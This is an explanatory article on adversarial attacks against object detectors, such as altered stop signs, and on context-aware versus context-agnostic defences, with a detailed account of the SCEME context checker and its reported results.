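# Context-aware and context-agnostic defences against adversarial examples in object detection, and whether the detector must change

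## What is an adversarial attack on an object detector, and what is scene context?

Object detection is the computer vision task of locating and naming the objects in an image. Self-driving and driver-assistance systems depend on it to find pedestrians and road signs, and it is also used in video surveillance, traffic monitoring and medical imaging. The neural networks that do this, called object detectors, perform well on ordinary photographs but are fairly easy to mislead on purpose. An attacker can change an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to see, or stick a printed pattern on something in front of the camera. The detector may then mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that are not there. Researchers have developed many defences, which divide roughly by whether they use the scene around an object to judge the detector's output.

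### What a detector outputs

For each object, a detector returns a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label from a fixed list such as "person" or "stop sign", and usually a confidence score. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, describe each object with five values: two coordinates for a corner of the box, its height, its width and the class. Many detectors also compute an objectness score, the estimated probability that a box contains an object of any class. An image classifier is simpler and returns one label for the whole picture.

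Detectors score far more candidate boxes than they output. Most designs discard boxes with low confidence and, where several boxes overlap heavily on one object, keep only the highest-scoring one (non-maximum suppression). Where the candidate boxes come from depends on the design, which matters for defences.

Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) works in two stages. In the first, a stack of network layers turns the image into a grid of features, which are numerical summaries of what each part of the image looks like. A small network then slides over this grid. At each position, it scores nine reference boxes (three sizes in three shapes) on how likely they are to contain an object, and adjusts their edges. A typical grid has about 2,400 positions, so this produces more than 20,000 candidate boxes. The detector needs only about 300 of them, called region proposals. In the second stage,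 it uses the features inside each proposal to assign a class or "background" and refine the box.

YOLO is the best-known single-stage detector. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes the original version, in which one network divides the image into a 7×7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, and class probabilities for each cell. A box's confidence is meant to equal the probability that it contains an object multiplied by how well it fits. Fit is measured by intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Using a single pass made YOLO fast, at 45 images a second against the 5 that Ren and colleagues reported for their largest model. But YOLO has no separate proposal stage, so a defence that takes region proposals as input can't be transferred from Faster R-CNN to YOLO without changes.

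A third, newer family of detectors is built on transformers. These detectors predict the whole set of objects directly, and the original design, DETR, uses neither reference boxes nor non-maximum suppression. DETR's descendants hold the best results on the major detection benchmarks, according to *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026). Much of the literature on defences predates the shift to transformers and concerns Faster R-CNN or some version of YOLO.

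### How an attacker changes the image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. If x is the clean image and δ the change, the altered image is x′ = x + δ, and the attacker searches for a δ that spoils the output while staying small. The usual measure of "small" is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

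The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and a common choice is 8/255. Colour values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255, so this budget allows every value to move up or down by at most 8.

To find δ, the attacker can use the same gradients that engineers use to train the network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) is the early source for the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) writes as

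x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the training loss, which is high when the output disagrees with the correct answer y. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss, and the method moves the value by ε in that direction. Stronger attacks take many small steps and clip the result after each one to keep the change within the budget.

Ten such steps can be enough to destroy a modern detector's accuracy. With a budget of 8/255, Jayasundara and colleagues reduced DETR's mean average precision (mAP) on a standard test set from 42.1 to 0.97. mAP is a score out of 100 that rewards both correct labels and well-placed boxes. Their attack disrupts the transformer's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the image draws on every other part. An attack need not be so specialised, since the strongest earlier one under the same budget already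 reduced mAP to roughly 4.

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern. The attacker can set the pixels within a small area to any value but cannot change the rest of the image. An attacker can also print a patch and use it on a physical object, provided that it still works when the distance, angle and light change. To achieve this, attackers optimise the pattern over many sampled views of the object at once and penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), a review of defences against norm-bounded attacks, excludes patches because they involve a different threat model. That seems right, so a defence's success against one type of attack is weak evidence that it will succeed against the other.

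### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its architecture, weights and gradients. In a black-box attack the attacker knows none of this and can at most submit images and observe the output. A common black-box method is to build the attack on a substitute detector and hope it transfers to the target. Nguyen and colleagues add a gray-box category for partial knowledge.

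These terms describe what an attacker knows about the detector, which papers do not always distinguish from what the attacker knows about the defence. An attacker may have every weight of the detector without knowing that anything is checking its output. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind and is usually the harder test of that defence.

*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three attack goals. A miscategorisation attack makes the detector give an object the wrong label. A hiding attack makes it miss an object, either because the confidence drops too low or because the detector labels the region as background. An appearing attack makes it report an object where there is only background. Other papers use "vanishing" or "disappearance" for hiding, and "fabrication" or "creation" for appearing.

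Hiding an object from a detector is harder than fooling a classifier, because one box above the detection threshold is enough for a detection. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked YOLO v2, which predicts five boxes in each of 361 grid cells. They optimised the pattern to push the highest "stop sign" probability across all boxes below that threshold. The pattern also had to work whatever the sign's position and size in the frame, whereas a classifier usually receives an image cropped and centred on the object.

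### The stop sign that becomes a speed limit sign

Suppose somebody puts stickers on a stop sign at a pedestrian crossing, and a car's detector labels it as a speed limit sign. This standard example in the field comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

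That experiment used a classifier on cropped signs, though, and its result did not necessarily carry over to detectors. In the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported a negative result for YOLO and Faster R-CNN. In their 2018 paper, however, Eykholt and colleagues used a printed poster to hide stop signs from YOLO v2 in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. The same poster, made without using Faster R-CNN, fooled that detector in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors.

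Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published hiding attacks on four commercial car models from best-selling US brands, developing each attack against a substitute detector. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute and car, 28 had no effect. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one detector to another.

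One likely reason is that many of these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. A hiding attack then has to succeed whenever the car might register the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues did not test relabelling, so as far as their study goes, the speed-limit version of the story is only an illustration, though still a good one for explaining scene context.

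### Scene context

A person looking at this crossing would see a speed limit sign where a stop sign should be. Scene context is the set of regularities behind that judgement: which objects occur together, where and how large they are relative to one another, what is behind them, and what type of scene it is. Li and colleagues sort these regularities into four relations, which apply to the stop sign as follows:

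- Between regions of the same object. Faster R-CNN typically proposes several overlapping regions for one sign, and all of them should get the same label. If two come back as "stop sign" and a third as something else, at least one label is wrong.
- Between one object and another. A stop sign tends to share the picture with other things found at junctions, such as a street nameplate, and their relative positions and sizes follow a pattern.
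- Between an object and the background. The stop line and the zebra crossing are painted on the road surface near the sign.
- Between an object and the whole scene. The image as a whole looks like a road junction, and that makes some signs more likely than others.

The attacker in the example has altered only the sign, so the rest of the junction still fits a stop sign better than a speed limit sign. Context makes a label more or less likely but seldom rules one out. Wang and colleagues point out that 25 mph signs usually stand in residential or school districts, where children may be crossing, so a speed limit sign near a crossing is plausible.

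Li and colleagues start from people's ability to notice an object that is out of place, but do not explain it. A plausible explanation is that people use the scene to identify objects. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) observe in *Microsoft COCO* that many objects in everyday photographs are too small or too ambiguous to identify without context. Someone who relies on the street to recognise a distant sign already expects a certain kind of sign, so a wrong one stands out.

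Detectors already use some context. YOLO computes each prediction from the entire image, which Redmon and colleagues say is why it makes fewer than half as many background errors as Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN. But detectors use this context implicitly, through the same features that the attacker manipulates, and this has not stopped the attacks.

### How to score a checker

Many defences add a checker, a component that flags an image or a region as attacked. A checker usually gives each region a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Its recall is the share of attacked regions it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean regions it flags.

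Suppose that four attacked regions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The results depend on where the threshold is:

| Threshold | Attacked regions flagged | Recall | Clean regions flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

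The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, summarises the checker's performance in one number, which equals the probability that a random attacked region scores higher than a random clean one. Here, the attacked region scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect checker would score 1.

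Papers often report ROC-AUC because it does not depend on a threshold, but anyone deploying a checker has to choose a threshold, and usually needs very few false alarms. A checker that tested all 300 proposals in a clean image at a false positive rate of 1% would raise about three false alarms per image. Lowering the false positive rate to a tolerable level can greatly reduce recall. In a test on 1,000 altered stop signs, Li and colleagues' context checker caught 93% at a false positive rate of 10%, but only 54% at 0.1%.

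### Two datasets, and how much context they contain

These experiments repeatedly use two collections of labelled photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. PASCAL VOC has 20 object categories and about 11,000 images, with an average of 2.3 objects from 1.4 categories per image. MS COCO has 328,000 images. Lin and colleagues describe 91 categories, but the version researchers normally test on has 80, and its images average 7.7 objects from 3.5 categories. MS COCO's images contain more objects and categories partly by design. A search for "dog" mostly returns portraits of dogs, so Lin and colleagues searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which found cluttered everyday scenes.

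This limits what a context check can do on each dataset. An image with two objects has one pair to compare, while an image with eight has 28. A VOC photograph of a single aeroplane has no pairs, so a checker can use only the overlapping regions, the background and the overall scene.

COCO's boxes cover "things" such as people and cars, but not what Lin and colleagues call "stuff", such as sky, street and grass. The zebra crossing in the stop-sign example is part of the street, so a detector trained on COCO's boxes would not output it. A checker that uses the crossing would have to get it from the pixels or from the detector's internal features.

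## What separates context-aware from context-agnostic defences, and is it the same as whether the detector must change?

A context-aware defence uses scene context to detect or resist an attack, and a context-agnostic defence makes no explicit use of it. Neither definition depends on whether the detector must change. The two distinctions are easy to confuse, though, because Li and colleagues designed SCEME, which they believed to be the first context check for object detection, around a single detector, Faster R-CNN.

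### Where the terms come from

In 2020, Li and colleagues called feature squeezing, the method they compared SCEME with, "context-agnostic". Feature squeezing reduces an image's colour depth and smooths it, then checks whether the predictions change. In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) extended the term to most of the field, covering four kinds of defence: adversarial training (training the model on attacked images), stronger network architectures, input transformations and denoising. They contrasted these with two context-based checkers, SCEME and the later SCENE-BERT.

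The distinction matters to Cai and colleagues, who were designing an attack, because a context check makes the attacker's job harder. Their context model records which pairs of labels occur together in the training images. A list of detected objects passes the check if every pair on it has occurred together at least once. For example, a list containing a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign passes. If an attacker changes the crosswalk's label to "boat", the list fails because boats and stop signs never occur together in the training images. If the attacker also changes the stop sign's label to "water", the list passes again. A denoiser ignores the combination of labels, so it works the same way in both cases.

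The four context-agnostic kinds differ in what they do to the detector. Adversarial training and new architectures change it, while input transformations and denoising can leave it unchanged. Context-aware defences differ in how much they depend on a particular detector. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, objected that SCEME, which several of them had helped build, was "deeply coupled with Faster R-CNN". SCEME depends on region proposals, which YOLO lacks, and needs retraining whenever the network inside Faster R-CNN changes. Their alternative, SCENE-BERT, is a language model that checks the detector's list of labels and rough positions and works with either detector.

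The term "context-aware" can mislead because papers use it differently. Cai and colleagues use "context-aware detector" to mean a detector with an explicit consistency check on its results. Yin and colleagues use "context-aware object detection" for methods that use context to make a detector more accurate, without considering an attacker.

### Four levels of access to the detector

"Changing the detector" is only the most demanding thing a defence can require. From least to most, the levels of access are:

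1. Altering only the input. The defence changes the image before the detector receives it and needs nothing back.
2. Reading the output. The defence receives the final boxes, labels and perhaps confidence scores. It may also alter the input, for example to compare the output before and after.
3. Reading internal features. The defence takes values from inside the network, such as region proposals or the features of each region. The detector's weights stay frozen, meaning that nobody adjusts them.
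4. Changing the detector. Someone retrains its weights or alters its architecture.

A defence that needs more than one of these belongs at the most demanding level. Defences that only alter the input or read the output are detector-independent, so they can work with a detector whose internals are inaccessible. Those that read internal features or change the detector are detector-coupled and need rebuilding when the detector changes.

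The distinction between a detector's output and its internal features is slightly unclear, because the overlapping boxes it discards during non-maximum suppression are predictions, but a packaged product may not expose them.

Detector-independent defences may still need training of their own. Yin and colleagues trained SCENE-BERT on a dataset's correct labels, without running a detector. They expect it to work with any detector trained on the same dataset. A detector with different classes would presumably need a new version of SCENE-BERT, because its vocabulary combines the dataset's class names with positions in the image.

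### Use of context against access

The answers to the two questions can combine in eight ways, and seven of these combinations have a published example. Some of the examples come from two surveys. One of them, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025), describes PatchZero, which uses a separate network to mark the pixels of a suspected patch and replaces them with the average pixel value. The survey also covers Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy, which identifies patches by the traces they leave in a network's deep features. It classes this defence as one that modifies the image and not the model, so the defence appears to leave the model's weights unchanged.

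The Transformer-Encoder Module is one of the defences in *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*. It passes the detector's extracted features through a transformer, which can relate an object to its surroundings. A new classifier then assigns the labels.

| Access to the detector | Context-aware | Context-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Alters only the input | No clear example | PatchZero |
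| Reads the output | SCENE-BERT | Feature squeezing |
| Reads internal features, weights frozen | SCEME | Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy |
| Changes the weights or architecture | Transformer-Encoder Module | Adversarial training |

The cell is empty because a defence that only alters the input never receives the list of reported objects, so it can't check whether they fit the scene. Some of these defences come close to using context. Jedi, another patch defence that Chattopadhyay and colleagues cover, removes a suspected patch and fills the gap using the surrounding pixels, but this doesn't require knowing which objects belong together.

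The Transformer-Encoder Module could arguably go one row higher, since it also works on features the detector has already extracted. It is in the bottom row because its classifier assigns the final labels, so installing it replaces part of the detector.

SCEME does not require changing or retraining the detector, although people often say that context-based defences do, probably with SCEME in mind. Li and colleagues froze the weights of Faster R-CNN while they trained SCEME, and SCEME checks the labels that this frozen detector produces. The detector's own accuracy on clean images therefore stays exactly the same. SCEME does need access to the detector's internal features, and someone must retrain SCEME when the detector changes, which is a real drawback, particularly for a team that updates its detector often.

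SCEME also learns to label objects during training, and Li and colleagues observed that it did so better than the underlying Faster R-CNN. The published defence doesn't use these labels in place of the detector's, but an operator could, and SCEME would then be part of a modified detector, much like the Transformer-Encoder Module.

The statement is wrong about SCENE-BERT too, since it needs no internal access. It fits adversarial training much better, and adversarial training is context-agnostic.

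### How surveys sort defences

Surveys mostly classify defences by function, which answers neither question directly. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* has six groups, and its table of techniques places 23 entries in them:

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 12 |
| Detection of adversarial noise | 1 |
| Architecture changes | 3 |
| Ensembles of several detectors | 4 |
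| Certified defences, which aim at a provable guarantee | 2 |

Several of these groups include defences that need different levels of access to the detector. Among the ensembles, FUSE trains several detectors together so that they make different mistakes, while EDI selects a good team from existing detectors. Median smoothing, a certified defence, runs an unmodified detector on about 2,000 samples per image and combines the results, which takes a lot of computation but no retraining.

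The survey's only context-based entry is the Transformer-Encoder Module, which it classifies as an architecture change. It cites neither SCEME nor SCENE-BERT. The survey's exclusion of patch attacks doesn't explain the omission, because Yin and colleagues tested SCENE-BERT only against digital attacks. The survey's categories may partly explain it, because the survey defines detection of adversarial noise as filtering out attacked inputs "before inference", meaning before the detector runs, and a checker that reads the detector's output has to run afterwards.

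The survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues divides defences for object detection into certifiable defences, model modification and sample modification. The last two groups correspond fairly well to changing the detector and altering the input. The survey has no separate group for defences that check the detector's output. DetectorGuard, for example, compares an ordinary detector's boxes with a second network's estimate of where objects are, and raises an alert if the boxes miss some of those objects. It is listed under certifiable defences because it comes with a guarantee. None of the 11 defences in this part of the survey checks whether objects fit the scene.

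The defences in the two surveys also seem to differ considerably in how often they change the detector. Adversarial training alone makes up 12 of the 23 entries in the survey that excludes patches. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mainly cover patch defences, and by their descriptions 8 of the 11 leave the detector's weights unchanged. The type of attack may therefore be a better guide to whether the detector must change than the use of context is.

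The two surveys also categorise defences differently. Gabor layers replace some of a detector's ordinary filters with filters from classical image processing. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* lists them under adversarial training, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues list them under model modification. Both categories are reasonable, and both involve changing the detector.

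### Consistency checks that may not count as context

Many defences look for predictions that contradict one another, and it is debatable how many of them use context. Yin and colleagues mention a check for semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel) that compares each pixel's prediction with those around it. They also mention one that compares neighbouring frames of a video, and another that compares a video's pictures with its sound. *ADC* (2021), a paper on attacks that evade context checks, discusses the segmentation and video checks alongside SCEME. It treats context broadly, as the relationships typical of the training samples.

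A narrower test seems more useful here, namely whether the check depends on knowledge of what belongs together in a scene. A check between video frames would accept a boat on a motorway as long as the boat appeared in every frame, and the segmentation check would accept it if the boat's pixels were consistent with one another. By this test, both are consistency checks but not context-aware defences. One of SCEME's four relations, the agreement between overlapping regions of the same object, also fails the test, but SCEME still counts as context-aware because of the other three.

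A recent example shows how well a check can work without any scene context. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run two models on the same image. One is an object detector, and the other does instance segmentation, which means that it outlines each object and labels it. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently, for example with an intersection over union above 50%. If M objects match, and the two models report N₁ and N₂ objects, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two matching shares:

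C = 2 · (M/N₁) · (M/N₂) / (M/N₁ + M/N₂)

Suppose the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model reports eight, and six match. The matching shares are 0.6 and 0.75, so C is about 0.67. The checker flags the image if C is below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images, using 40-step attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Every pair reached a ROC-AUC above 0.85, and most exceeded 0.95. The check can work even when the attack damages both models. An attack on one version of Faster R-CNN reduced its mAP from 30.2 to 0.18 and a similar segmentation model's from 19.8 to 1.5, but the two models made different mistakes. Each perturbation was optimised against only one model, and an attack on both at once would be a harder test. In the grid, this defence belongs with feature squeezing because it reads the output and is context-agnostic, so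 it would accept an elephant on a motorway if both models reported one.

### Context inside the detector

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) attribute detectors' implicit use of context to the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given prediction. The older detector R-CNN processed each proposed region separately and so used no context, but it was slower and less accurate. In Faster R-CNN and YOLO, each prediction's receptive field can cover the whole image.

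Current detectors still depend on scene context. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) took COCO photographs containing a single object and replaced the background with another natural scene. Across five detectors, including a recent YOLO and three transformer-based models, the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%. Artefacts from pasting objects onto new backgrounds could explain some of these misses, but the paper also reports a link in unmodified photographs between misses and how well the object suits its scene.

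An attacker can exploit this dependence. Saha and colleagues put a patch in the corner of an image, away from the objects they wanted to hide, and reduced YOLOv2's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 76.0 to 55.4. They call contextual reasoning a "double-edged sword", and their defence, Grad-Defense, retrains the detector to use less of it. During training, they measure how strongly each position (i, j) in an intermediate layer influences the score of a detected object, and scale these influences so that they add up to 1. Writing the scaled influence as β̂ᵢⱼ and the object's bounding box as B, they add this term to the training loss:

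L = −Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈B β̂ᵢⱼ

The term reaches its minimum of −1 when all the influence comes from inside the box. Saha and colleagues also tried shrinking the network's later filters, but this gave poor accuracy on clean images.

Grad-Defense is hard to classify because its design centres on context, but the resulting detector resists attacks by relying on context less. Under the definitions used here, it is context-agnostic, and it changes the detector's weights. It conflicts with SCEME less than it appears to, because Grad-Defense limits the context that influences a label, while SCEME uses context to check a label that already exists. In principle, an operator could add a context check to a detector trained to ignore the surroundings, and the check would then be more independent of the errors it is meant to catch.

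## How does a context check that reads the detector's internal features work?

SCEME, short for Structure ContExt ModEl, takes the features of each region proposal from Faster R-CNN, along with the label the detector gives it. One network computes how each region relates to the rest of the image. A set of smaller networks, one per category, then checks whether that relationship is normal for the label. If it isn't, SCEME flags the region as attacked.

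Li and colleagues designed SCEME to defend against an attacker who knows the detector's weights and training data and alters one object or one area of background. They assumed that the attacker does not target the first stage of Faster R-CNN, since they knew of no attacks on region proposals. The assumption matters because SCEME can only check regions that the first stage proposes. In their hiding attacks, the first stage failed to propose any region for the hidden object less than 1% of the time.

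### From proposals to a graph

For each proposal, Faster R-CNN condenses the matching part of its feature grid into a fixed-length list of numbers. In SCEME, this list has 4,096 numbers and is called the region feature, r. SCEME treats each region as a node in a graph, adds one node for the whole scene, and connects every node to every other.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe the closest forerunner of this design in *Structure Inference Net*, a model for making detectors more accurate. Faster R-CNN sometimes labelled boats on a river as cars, and they wanted the river to count as evidence against that label. Their model connects each proposed region to every other in a graph, which has 16,256 directed links for 128 proposals per image. Adding the model to Faster R-CNN raised mAP on PASCAL VOC from 73.2 to 76.0.

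Not all of these links are equally informative. A nearby keyboard is better evidence for a computer mouse than a distant cup is. Liu and colleagues therefore give the link from region j to region i a weight:

eⱼᵢ = relu(Wₚ Rⱼᵢ) · tanh(Wᵥ[fᵢ, fⱼ])

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the two regions' features, and Wₚ and Wᵥ are learned weights. Rⱼᵢ contains 12 numbers describing the sizes and relative positions of the two boxes. The relu function replaces negative values with zero, so an implausible layout can set a link to zero. The tanh function gives a value between −1 and 1 that depends on what the two regions look like.

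SCEME calculates its attention scores in a similar way. For each region, it multiplies the features of all the other regions by their scores and adds them up to form a message, v, that summarises the rest of the image for that region. The training data doesn't specify which proposals cover the same object and which cover background, so the attention has to learn which regions are useful. Each region also receives the scene node's feature as a second, separate message.

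### What the gates record

SCEME combines a region's feature with a message using a gated recurrent unit (GRU). Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) introduced this component in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, where it carries information from one word of a sentence to the next. With the region feature r as the unit's memory and v as its input, the equations are:

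γᵣ = σ(Wᵣ[v, r])

γᵤ = σ(Wᵤ[v, r])

r̃ = tanh(Wv + U(γᵣ ⊙ r))

r_new = γᵤ ⊙ r + (1 − γᵤ) ⊙ r̃

The brackets join two lists end to end, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Wᵣ, Wᵤ, W and U are learned weights.

The reset gate γᵣ controls how much of the region's own feature goes into the proposed replacement, r̃. When it is close to 0, the replacement depends almost entirely on the message. The update gate γᵤ controls how much of the original feature is kept. Suppose one entry of r is 0.8 and its replacement is 0.2. If the update gate is 0.9, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the surroundings have barely changed it. If the gate is 0.3, the new value is 0.38.

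SCEME has two of these units, one for the message from the scene and one for the message from the other regions. It averages their outputs to get an updated feature, r′. A new classifier and box regressor then use r′ to predict the object's label and position. Li and colleagues trained the units to make these predictions accurate. They also used dropout, randomly blanking out parts of r during training, to make the model rely more on the surroundings.

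The attack check doesn't use the new label. It uses the gates, which Li and colleagues combine with the original region feature to form the context profile:

x = [r, γᵤ₁, γᵤ₂, γᵣ₁, γᵣ₂]

The profile has five lists of 4,096 numbers, 20,480 in total. It describes how the region's feature responded to the neighbouring objects, but doesn't name them. The check relies on this response being similar for most clean examples of a category. One drawback is that an alarm doesn't indicate which object or relation caused it.

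### One auto-encoder per category

An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. SCEME has a separate auto-encoder for each category, including background. In *Supplementary Material for “Connecting the Dots”*, Li, Zhu and colleagues report that the first layer reduces each of the five lists from 4,096 numbers to 256, and that later layers combine the lists and compress them to seven numbers. Seven numbers can't hold an arbitrary profile, so the auto-encoder accurately reconstructs only the kinds of profile that were common in its training data.

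The auto-encoders train only on clean images. This is an advantage over many earlier checkers, which need large numbers of attacked examples and may therefore depend on the attacks in their training data.

Training sorts the profiles by the label the detector gave, which may be wrong. If Faster R-CNN regularly mistakes a certain kind of van for a bus, the profiles of those vans count as normal for the bus auto-encoder. This should reduce false alarms, but it also means SCEME is not a general check on the detector's mistakes.

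At test time, SCEME passes the profile to the auto-encoder for the category the detector predicted. It then compares the reconstruction with the original profile and flags the region if the error exceeds a threshold. A large error can come from an unusual region feature, unusual gates, or a combination of the two that is rare for that category.

### The stop sign, step by step

Suppose that the detector can recognise both stop signs and speed limit signs, and somebody has put stickers on the stop sign at the pedestrian crossing:

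1. Faster R-CNN proposes several overlapping regions on the sign, and others on the street nameplate, the cars and the road surface.
2. The stickers have altered the sign's region feature, so the detector labels the region "speed limit".
3. SCEME sends that region a message from the other regions and one from the whole scene. Both still describe a junction.
4. The GRUs combine these messages with the altered feature, and SCEME stores the feature and the four gate lists as the context profile.
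5. Because the label is "speed limit", the profile goes to the speed-limit auto-encoder, which has trained on clean speed limit signs in their usual places.
6. The auto-encoder reconstructs the profile poorly, and SCEME flags the region.

If the stickers had hidden the sign, the detector would have labelled the region as background, and SCEME would have passed the profile to the background auto-encoder. If the detector had reported a sign where none existed, SCEME would have used the auto-encoder for that false label.

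Steps 2 to 5 depend on the attacked network. The false label selects the auto-encoder, and the altered feature is part of the profile and is also used to calculate the gates. The attack affects the messages from the other regions less, but still reaches them through Faster R-CNN's wide receptive fields.

The checker can also flag the wrong object. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an attack made the detector label a horse as a bird. This changed the context profile of a person nearby, and SCEME flagged the person. Li and colleagues report that this happened rarely.

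### What needs training, and why another detector breaks the arrangement

SCEME trains its graph model together with its new classifier and box regressor for 250,000 iterations, while Faster R-CNN stays frozen. It then extracts context profiles from the training images and trains the auto-encoders on them for 10 epochs (passes through the data). Finally, it sets the error threshold.

The check depends on what the 4,096 numbers in a region feature mean. A new backbone (the stack of layers that computes the features) gives them different meanings and possibly a different length. The GRUs' weights then no longer fit, so the old gate values and auto-encoders are useless too. This is why the check needs the retraining that Yin and colleagues objected to. Retraining the same backbone on new data could cause the same problem, even if the detector's output format doesn't change.

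YOLO has no region proposals for SCEME to use as nodes, but a similar check may still be possible for other detectors. Liu and colleagues describe their graph model as independent of the detector, provided that it receives features for the objects, the scene and the relationships, though they demonstrated it only on Faster R-CNN. An engineer could perhaps use YOLO's final boxes to crop features from its internal grid, but this would be a new checker and would need its own training and tests.

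The auto-encoders also need many examples of each category, which COCO doesn't always provide. COCO has more than 100,000 labelled people but fewer than 1,000 hair dryers. Li and colleagues therefore trained auto-encoders for only 11 of its 80 object categories, plus background. Ten were the categories with the most profiles: car, dining table, chair, bowl, giraffe, person, zebra, elephant, cow and cat. They added stop signs because these were prominent in earlier research.

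In COCO, 69 categories, including "truck", had no auto-encoder, so an attacker who changed a label to one of them would have faced no check. The COCO experiments included only attacks that produced a label with an auto-encoder, so their results don't cover those 69 categories. In PASCAL VOC, all 20 categories had an auto-encoder.

### The results from 2020

Li and colleagues tested miscategorisation, hiding and appearing attacks, each in a digital and a "physical" form. The digital attacks made small changes to pixels inside the object's box. The physical ones used smooth, printable sticker patterns, but they were added to the photographs by computer. Li and colleagues argue that this favours the attacker, who controls exactly how the stickers look in the image, but the results don't show how SCEME performs with real stickers and a camera.

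The table gives the ROC-AUC for each attack, measured on individual regions. The last column is the full model's ROC-AUC minus that of a version that uses only the region feature.

| Dataset and attack | Feature squeezing | Co-occurrence graph | SCEME, region feature only | SCEME, full | Gain from gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, digital miscategorisation | 0.724 | 0.675 | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.072 |
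| VOC, digital hiding | 0.620 | – | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.005 |
| VOC, digital appearing | 0.597 | – | 0.828 | 0.869 | 0.041 |
| VOC, physical miscategorisation | 0.779 | 0.810 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.026 |
| VOC, physical hiding | 0.661 | – | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.012 |
| VOC, physical appearing | 0.653 | – | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.043 |
| COCO, digital miscategorisation | 0.681 | 0.605 | 0.901 | 0.959 | 0.058 |
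| COCO, digital hiding | 0.682 | – | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.008 |
| COCO, digital appearing | 0.578 | – | 0.810 | 0.886 | 0.076 |
| COCO, physical miscategorisation | 0.699 | 0.546 | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.017 |
| COCO, physical hiding | 0.687 | – | 0.954 | 0.968 | 0.014 |
| COCO, physical appearing | 0.540 | – | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.018 |

The full model beat both alternatives in all twelve tests, and its ROC-AUC exceeded 0.95 in nine. Its weakest results were against digital appearing attacks. Changing how the digital noise was generated affected the results only modestly. When Li and colleagues replaced the iterative miscategorisation attack with the one-step fast gradient sign method, ROC-AUC rose from 0.938 to 0.947 on VOC and fell from 0.959 to 0.915 on COCO. None of the attacks was adapted to evade the context check.

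The comparison with feature squeezing is probably too favourable to SCEME. Feature squeezing was designed for image classifiers, so Li and colleagues applied it to a separate classifier trained on cropped objects. The attacks, however, targeted Faster R-CNN. If an altered object didn't also fool the separate classifier, that classifier's predictions might have stayed stable, giving feature squeezing no change to detect.

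The co-occurrence graph is a simpler context check. It takes the 20 most confident proposals and compares their labels with how often those categories appear together in the training images. It can't represent background, so it has no results for hiding and appearing attacks. Its ROC-AUC for physical miscategorisation on COCO is 0.546, barely better than chance, so co-occurrence statistics alone are a poor check, at least in this form.

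### How much of the performance comes from context?

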